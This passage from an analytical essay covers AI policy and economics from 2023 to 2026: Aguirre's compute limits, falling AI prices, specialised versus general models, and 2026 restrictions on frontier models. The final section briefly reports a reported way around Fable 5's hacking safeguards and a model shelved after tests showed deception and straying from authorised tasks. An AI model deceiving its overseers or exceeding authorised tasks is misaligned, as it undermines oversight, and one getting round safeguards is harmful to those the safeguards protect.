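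A fixed limit would still slow progress, though perhaps not by much. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that computing power and algorithms together improve AI's effective capability 12- to 15-fold a year. If algorithms alone account for a sixfold gain, a thousandfold improvement that used to take a little under three years would take just under four once models reached the limit. Aguirre's counting rules also leave algorithm research largely unrestricted, because the computing used on discarded trial models doesn't count towards the final model's total.

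Aguirre answers that the limits can change. The international agency could lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers found a way to guarantee safety. If computing power stopped being a useful measure, governments would have to regulate risks and capabilities directly. He argues that even a temporary limit would provide valuable time and give governments control over the process.

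A falling limit on computing would affect general assistants much sooner than narrow tools. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, so a limit that started at GPT-4's level and fell sixfold a year would take more than six years to affect a system like AlphaFold. Regulators could exempt existing models by holding each one to the limit in force when it was trained, but developers also use new methods to improve old models.

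The adjustments would have to begin almost immediately. By December 2026, 21 months after Aguirre published his figures, sixfold annual progress would have required a limit of about 4 × 10²⁵, and 2.5-fold annual progress a limit of 2 × 10²⁶. According to Kaplan, most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶. Some of the world's most capable models might therefore have qualified for Aguirre's exemption for small systems, although his broader way of counting would put some of them above the threshold.

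### Rival states

A developer can escape a national ban by moving abroad, so Aguirre wants at least the United States and China to agree on his limits. He thinks both have a selfish reason to do so, because superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it, and the race therefore only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first." Governments have also passed up other military technologies, such as genetically modified soldiers, which they could probably have engineered.

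The comparison with soldiers supports only voluntary restraint. Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want. A treaty would therefore depend on whether each government believes it could control a superintelligence. If Chinese or American leaders thought their engineers could do so, they would gain most by cheating while the other side complied. Secure chips would make cheating harder, at least until a country that rejected the treaty could make its own chips.

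Aguirre's plan allows the American pause to end if other countries refuse to join. That keeps the United States from being the only country to stop, but one determined rival could restart the race. He would also support *A Narrow Path*, a stricter proposal that would put all frontier development under one international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will.

### Assistants that turn into agents

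Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it so, because turning an assistant into an agent takes little work. Without that rule, a developer could sell a powerful model as a passive assistant and leave its customers to add the autonomy.

The rule also covers far more systems now than when he wrote. The strongest general models of late 2026 readily work as agents, so they would belong in RT-3 even if a hospital only asked them questions. RT-2 may have hardly any systems left that are general and expert but passive, the kind of tool many people would most like to keep.

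Developers could try to build such systems deliberately, and Aguirre suggests training models that are poor at planning ahead, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. But he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent, and that strengthening one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others. Customers would also have a reason to undo the restrictions, because agents can do more for them. For models that anyone can download, Aguirre wants regulators to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can.

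### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks people could have nearly everything they want from AI without AGI, because they have barely begun to use what already exists. Scientists with better tools could speed up medicine and physics without being replaced by machines. Several limited systems could also work together under human supervision, much like Drexler's services. A developer might devote half of a given computing budget to general training and half to one field. Aguirre expects the resulting system to be superhuman in that field, with nearly human general understanding to catch the mistakes that purely narrow systems make in unusual cases.

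He also cites work by Korinek and colleagues in which automation raises wages up to a point, after which wages collapse because machines replace people altogether. He thinks stopping short of AGI would let society gain the productivity without the collapse in wages. But his tiers classify systems by their abilities, not by how much of the economy they automate, so many narrow tools together could pass that point.

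Such laws would delay some benefits, including the growth that RAND's model attributes to agents. Aguirre acknowledges that delaying cures for diseases would be a real loss, but he argues that humanity can always build AGI later, once it is safe, whereas it may not recover from building it too early. He adds that almost everyone would still be there to enjoy the rewards. This is reasonable for a delay of a few years. However, about 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a 20-year delay, including any whom AGI could have saved. The case for a long delay therefore depends on the risk of disaster being substantial, and on using the time to reduce it.

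### Adoption by late 2026

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had adopted a prohibition like the one Aguirre proposes. A 2023 US executive order had required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it before Aguirre published his essay. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. As Aguirre complains, it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and it exempts military systems. Most AI companies opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Aguirre considered undemanding, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

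Aguirre was still campaigning in May 2026. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argued for purpose-built tools under human control, with liability, limits on access and international cooperation. The American government and some companies restricted particular models that year, but general agents remained on sale to the public.

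## Prices of AI and the place of specialised models, 2023 to 2026

Companies sold general agents to the public in 2026, and the prices of those agents are direct evidence of how close the world is to a scenario in which general AI is costly. Claims that AI is getting cheaper and claims that it is getting more expensive can both be right, because they often refer to different quantities.

Suppose a law firm spends $1 per contract in 2025 to have an AI model check 100 contracts for errors. A year later, the same check costs 8 cents, but the firm instead uses a newer model that also negotiates changes with the other side. This costs $3 per contract, and the firm uses it on 1,000 contracts. The price of the same work has fallen by 92 percent, but the price per contract with the best model has tripled, and the firm's total spending has risen from $100 to $3,000.

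A lasting costly-general scenario requires the price of a fixed ability to stay high. If only the newest model is expensive, buyers can wait.

### The price of one exam score

GPQA Diamond is a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam with 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of scoring 75 percent on it. In January 2025 the cheapest model that could do so was from OpenAI's o3 series, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which reduced the price of the whole exam from $59 to 8 cents.

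Roodman and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, did the same for other scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score fell by 47 percent a quarter on average. Over a year that leaves

(1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.079,

or about a thirteenth of the original price. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report, measures this pace from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests it goes back to 2021. By the same comparison, AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing power and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries.

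The price of a new level of ability falls fastest at the start, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium while it is the only one with that ability, and loses the premium when competitors catch up.

For ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy, one estimate of the fall in price over a single year is even larger. Ghauri (2025), in *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*, compares two entries on the leaderboard of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. A preview of o3 solved about 75 percent of the puzzles at roughly $200 each, and GPT-5.1 did about as well a year later at $0.67 each. But OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so its price is an estimate. The foundation's first estimate was about $20 a puzzle, which would make the fall 30-fold. At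 higher scores, the foundation reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 90.5 percent at $11.64 a puzzle, compared with 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle for o3.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors may be paying for part of the price decline, because AI companies sell at a loss. Losses can't explain much of the decline. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3 percent of its revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered it, whereas the exam became more than 99 percent cheaper. Other companies may subsidise their customers more heavily.

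A more serious problem is that a model can match another's test score without matching its ability, for example because it saw some of the questions in training. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found signs of this in six of the nine tests that connect older models to newer ones. Removing those six tests barely changed the ranking of models, but prices then fell much more slowly under two of his three methods. GPT-5.6 Luna may therefore be a weaker substitute for o3 in office work than on tests.

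### Slower estimates

Other researchers also find falling prices, but the rates vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly drop to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest.

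Zhu's main index falls by only about 40 percent a year. He measured how list prices per token relate to ability across hundreds of models, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. His index also leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) also looked at prices per token and found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which means they fall by 47 and 36 percent a year.

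Nearly all of the fall in Zhu's index came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Models already on sale got only about 7 percent cheaper a year, so a company that never switches models saves little. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the data are consistent with a fall of up to 17 percent.

These rates imply very different futures for an expensive general system. If a price has to fall from P to a level Q at which people will buy, and it falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

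ln(P ÷ Q) ÷ ln(g).

In the earlier comparison of a tool and an agent, the agent cost $15 a try but would have needed to cost $5.05 to break even. The last column of the table shows how long a system that costs 200 times its break-even price would take to fall to that price.

| Yearly fall in price | From $15 to $5.05 | 200-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 5 months | 2.1 years |
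| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.67-fold (Zhu) | 26 months | 10.4 years |

Roodman and Bye's rate is most relevant to a buyer who can switch models freely and check the answers. Zhu's is closer to what a cautious company experiences if it stays with a few suppliers. Even at Zhu's rate, a system 200 times too expensive becomes affordable in about a decade, so general AI would remain costly permanently only if the trend stopped.

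Buyers ultimately care about finished work, but there is less evidence about its price. Zhu found no clear decline in price per completed task after adjusting for quality. However, he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. He acknowledges that he can't test Epoch AI's result with his data.

### The price of the best model's work

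Running the best model on a test became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The newest models are often larger and reason for longer before they answer. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question, so a buyer with a fixed budget saw progress at about half the measured rate.

The newest agents also complete longer tasks, so a higher bill isn't necessarily a worse deal. If the length of task they can finish doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year. If the bill grows at the same rate, the cost of doing an hour's worth of human work stays the same. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord investigated whether this hourly cost was rising.

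Ord started from a METR chart that shows how the length of software task an agent can complete half the time grows with the budget for each task. He divided the budget by the task length:

| | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, near its longest tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 |
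| o3, at its cheapest | $40 |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. He also warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1, an older and more expensive model, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been several times cheaper than the chart shows.

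Ord's method also overstates the cost of a typical task. Suppose an agent spends $3 on most two-hour tasks, but $40 on its rare successes with eight-hour ones. Those long successes help raise its measured limit to two hours, so the budget has to cover the $40. Ord's method then divides $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour, although the typical two-hour task costs $1.50 an hour.

This error appears large in METR's published data on individual runs. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50 percent limit, the run typically cost about 3 percent of what a person would have cost, and that share hasn't risen as models improved. Even if each run could cost no more than a thirty-second of human pay, the length of task that models could complete would still have doubled about every three months. Successful runs may be cheaper than average, and none of these figures include the cost of checking the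 work. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that agents complete longer tasks only by spending unaffordable sums.

*Agent economics* (2026), a post with a simple model of the subject, makes a different argument for high costs. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. Its success rate then halves with every additional half-life h:

success rate = 2^(−t ÷ h),

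where t is the length of the task. If an attempt costs c per hour of task and a person costs w per hour, the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than

h × log₂(w ÷ c).

If an agent has a half-life of one hour and costs $1.20 an hour, and a person costs $120 an hour, the limit is 6.6 hours. Reliability matters much more than price in this model, since doubling the agent's half-life raises the limit to 13.3 hours, while making the agent ten times cheaper raises it to 10.

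The limit is generous, because on a 6.6-hour task the agent succeeds once in 100 attempts and somebody has to recognise the success, so in that respect the model understates the problem. The post also suggests that better reliability requires a breakthrough that some people put 5 to 20 years away, but reliability has improved quickly. Under the model's assumption, the half-life equals METR's 50 percent task length, which rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in less than two years.

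### Total spending and the size of training runs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, equal to nearly 60 percent of its revenue that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the whole of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Total spending on AI can rise while prices fall. If the price of a fixed ability drops 13-fold while spending quadruples, the money could buy 52 times as much of the same work. In practice, much of it pays for research and harder tasks. In 2024, most of OpenAI's computers were neither serving customers nor training models for release.

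Some earlier writers expected rising training costs to stop progress. Educating Silicon's *The limits of dollar scaling, and four scenarios for near-future AI* (2024) noted that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train and that the cost of the largest models was rising tenfold every two years. At that rate, a single model would cost $1 trillion by 2031. The post gave a 40 percent chance to a scenario called "The Jetsons Pause", in which AI can do most office work but stalls just short of human level because nobody can afford the next training run. It added that people would keep the abilities AI had already reached, because trained models are relatively cheap to run.

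The trend would have put a leading model at about $3 billion in 2026. Yet most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan disclosed. The cost of such a run can be estimated by assuming a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40 percent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, less than a twentieth of the amount implied by the trend and not much more than GPT-4 cost. This excludes failed runs, experiments and salaries.

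According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, in which models learn by trial and error. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for larger runs, and guesses that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, the strongest models may still be getting more expensive to train.

Anthropic attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI takes over more research on algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He also believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he has no access to their data.

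In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ would have in 2024. This estimate is for training models; Gundlach and colleagues found a separate threefold yearly gain in running them. Both gains make it less likely that general AI will stay expensive, but Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

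### A forecast from 2023

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, gave the running cost of general AI its own probability in a 2023 forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less within 20 years. They split the question into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

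| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
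| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of the steps and got 0.4 percent. They rated a low enough running cost as the least likely step, so they thought general AI was much more likely to be expensive than affordable, even if the algorithms existed.

They estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80 percent chance that general AI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. They expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. Performing 10²⁰ operations a second would take 100,000 of the same $2-an-hour chips as before and cost $200,000 an hour. Hardware that is 100 times better would cut the cost to $2,000 an hour, and the program would still have to use only an eightieth as many operations to reach $25.

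Takahashi's estimate for the brain was only 10¹⁶. That takes ten chips, or $20 an hour, which is below the threshold even without better hardware. The low probability therefore depends mostly on the estimate used for the brain, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

Measured prices are better evidence, and so far they suggest that the 16 percent estimate was too low. Most of the agents in Ord's chart cost less than $25 an hour at their cheapest, and METR's typical successful runs cost about $4 an hour if a person costs $120 an hour. These figures cover only tasks that AI can already do, and the remaining tasks may take far more computing. Even if the forecast had treated a large enough fall in running costs as certain, it would have risen only to 2.5 percent, because it also depended on nine other steps.

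The forecast also distinguishes transformative AI from "expensive superhuman AGI" and "cheap but uneven AGI". The market in late 2026 is more like the uneven kind. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Cheap agents and expensive ones

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts its user connects. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI in a day, which would pay for ten years of this subscription.

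Nitta and Tanabe (2026), in *The Rise of Agentic AI and the Polarization of AI Costs*, describe the same split across the market. Chat stays free or cheap, while suppliers increasingly charge by use for the strongest models and for agents, which process far more text. They add that companies have begun to compare AI with a human worker rather than with a software tool, which makes a high price easier to justify.

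Price seems to limit the use of the strongest models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites billing data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, 28 percent of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and 8 percent to the more expensive Fable 5. Because these figures measure spending, Fable's share of the work was probably even smaller. Willison takes this as a sign that Fable's price made it less popular, though it was also newer, and companies need time to switch.

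Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test it passed 65 percent of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Which is the better buy depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a try costs $0.10 with Ergo and $1 with Opus, and failures are independent:

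| Cost of one check | Ergo, per success | Opus, per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic tests) | $0.15 | $1.18 |
| $2.83 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| $5.00 | $7.85 | $7.06 |

Where software can test the result, a buyer could also try Ergo first and use Opus only for the tasks Ergo fails, at an average cost of 45 cents a task. The more expensive model can cost less overall if a person has to check the result. Customers may therefore keep paying for the strongest general AI even when something nearly as good costs a tenth as much.

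Competition for chips could raise prices again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that computing could become more than ten times as expensive, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI. In Patel's view, AI is cheap compared with human labour partly because it can't yet do much of what top people do. Once it can, companies will outbid everyone who uses the same chips for something less valuable, such as short entertainment videos. Patel expects prices to stay high until robots can expand chip production.

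A shortage of that kind could produce a real costly-general scenario. Suppose the agent's price has fallen to $3 a try, or $16 per success, compared with $20.10 for the tool and a person together. If computing becomes ten times more expensive, the agent costs $30 a try and $70 per success. The shortage hardly affects narrow AI, which uses very little computing. The tool's price also rises tenfold, but only from 10 cents to $1, so the tool and a person together cost $21.

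Such a shortage would have to keep growing to keep prices high. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year for other reasons, that fall cancels a tenfold rise in about 11 months. Patel's argument therefore gives more reason to expect high prices for the newest general AI than for all general AI.

### Specialised systems in four fields

Cheap narrow systems also have to be good enough to do much of the world's work. Their record differs by field.

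In biology, specialised systems still do things that language models can't do alone. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that at a 2020 contest in predicting protein shapes, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8. General models are better at questions that draw on many kinds of knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent of its questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. AlphaFold can't answer such questions, but a general agent can run AlphaFold as a tool, so the two needn't compete.

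In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used a specialised program detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Reading mammograms suits a narrow system well because the images are much alike and hospitals take millions of them.

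Specialised models soon lost their advantage on written medical questions. Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google adapted to medicine, scored 86.5 percent on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues reported that GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 90.2 percent on the same questions when they gave it better instructions and worked examples.

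Google DeepMind switched from specialised systems to a general model for the International Mathematical Olympiad within a year, and its score rose. In 2024, its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 of 42 points. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a problem. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, read the problems in ordinary English and earned 35 points within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each.

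Narrow software is still important in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted papers reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean, the software that checks them, can't invent such proofs, but it removes most of the work of checking them. That work is often the main obstacle to using general agents.

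*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised coding model with a general one. OpenAI trained o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and added hand-written strategies for the contest. Under contest rules, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. The later o3, without such strategies, scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to specialisation, because o3 was also a newer and stronger model. But a company that spends a year building a specialised system has to compete with the general models that exist when it finishes.

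Specialised systems have kept their lead where the input is an unusual kind of data, such as protein sequences or X-rays, and where the same task recurs millions of times. They have lost it in fields where people work mostly with words, formulas or code. Much office work is of this kind, which counts against the widespread use of narrow AI that the costly-general scenario assumes.

### Small models inside agents

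Specialisation might survive as a way to make agents cheaper. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, argue that agents use large models for many steps that don't need them. An agent that books trips, for example, extracts dates from emails, fills in forms and formats summaries in much the same way each time. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can learn such steps, and running one with 7 billion costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

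"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" (2025) proposes that a company record what its agent asks the large model to do, remove private information, and group similar requests. The company would then train a small model for each group and send only unusual requests to the large one. The paper estimates that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the requests in three existing agent programs.

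If a small model costs a twentieth as much and handles a share s of equally large requests, the new bill is

(1 − s) + s ÷ 20

of the old one. A share of 40 percent saves 38 percent of the cost, and a share of 70 percent saves two thirds. However, easy requests tend to be short. If 70 percent of the requests account for only 20 percent of the tokens, the saving is just 19 percent.

Errors can easily cancel such a saving. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of getting each step right has a 95 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, that chance drops to 61 percent. Small models are therefore best suited to tasks where software can catch a bad step at once, for example when a form rejects an impossible date.

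Low demand is another problem, because large shared systems can be cheaper when they are busier, as the paper acknowledges. If a company's own small model works 5 percent of the time and a supplier's computers are busy 60 percent of the time, the company pays for 12 times as much computing capacity per request, which uses up most of a twentyfold advantage.

Nvidia has an interest in the conclusion. It sells the chips on which companies would train and run thousands of their models, including chips for personal computers and robots, and it publishes small models. But it also earns enormous sums from data centres that run large models, so it has some interest in the opposite conclusion too. The more important weakness is that the figures of 40 to 70 percent are judgements, made without rebuilding the three agents with small models and measuring the results.

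### Is the cheap AI narrow?

Much of the cheapest AI in 2026 is general. GPT-5.6 Luna answers questions on an exam covering three sciences for $0.0004 each, and it can also write and translate. The small models in Nvidia's proposal also start out general and become specialised only through extra training, a pattern Drexler noticed in 2023. Narrow systems such as mammogram readers are valuable, but most people who use cheap AI are not using them.

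Cheap general models are also not far behind the most capable ones. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests. For little more than the cost of electricity and a good home computer, people can therefore run general AI that does about as well on those tests as the best models of a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

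A model that is a year behind can still be much less capable. If task length doubles every three months and the best agent can do 12-hour tasks, an agent a year behind can do only 45-minute tasks. The gap may be wider in practice, because Epoch AI's comparison relies mostly on exam questions and people's preferences in short chats, where small models do relatively well.

In late 2026, the market is therefore divided mainly between short and long tasks. A clinic can have a cheap general model summarise a referral letter, translate it and draft a reply. If the clinic wants an agent to investigate a difficult case for a whole day, it still has to pay for one of the newest models, and probably for a doctor to check the result.

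## Restricted access to the strongest models in 2026

A clinic can buy a day's work from the newest model only if the developer is willing and allowed to sell it. In 2026, developers and the American government kept several of the strongest models from most customers, in some cases for only a couple of weeks.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it didn't plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

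Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, and set the price after that at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public. Fable models have Mythos-level abilities, but safeguards block or limit risky work in fields such as hacking and biology.

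### The export-control order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or the newer Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company switched off both models for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time.

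The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could also find them.

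*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the legal basis for the letter. The department relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another to require licences where a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

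On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave them to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials worried about cybersecurity had requested the restriction but did not order it. OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.

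The restriction covered all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the general release would follow on 9 July.

### Restrictions in the autumn

OpenAI next shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It did so without a government request. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No customers received the model, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

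Since 19 November, the American government has also required companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Data centres outside China had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips without importing them, and the rule blocks this unless the government grants a licence. Unlike the June letter, which singled out one developer, the rule is a general regulation.

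On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He said it did so because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic set no end date, but customers could still use the models it had already released. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

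The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its models' parameters from theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

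### Scarcity by permission and scarcity by price

Waiting for a model's price to fall doesn't help a buyer who lacks permission to use it. For example, a security audit that uses 20 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens would have cost $1,000 with Mythos Preview. It would cost $320 with its successor, Mythos 5.2, which is priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company willing to pay $400 could now afford the audit, but Anthropic still sells the model only to organisations it has vetted.

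Cheaper computing can widen the gap between companies with and without approval. For $1 million, an approved company could buy 1,000 of these audits at the old price and 3,125 at the new one, while a company without approval could buy none at either price. The gap matters more when the model is an agent, because whoever has access can use it to do extra work, including research on the next model. A developer that stops selling a model can usually keep using it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. Anthropic has begun to limit this advantage. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

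A restriction stops working if somebody else releases an equal model without one:

effective length = the shorter of (time until the restriction ends) and (time until an equal model is freely available).

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models at the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI came close much sooner with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol went on general sale 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at a fifth of that model's input price.

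Sol isn't a full substitute, though. It found weaknesses in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't build a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI sells it with safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model would undermine the restriction far more. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters.

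### How far open-weight models lag

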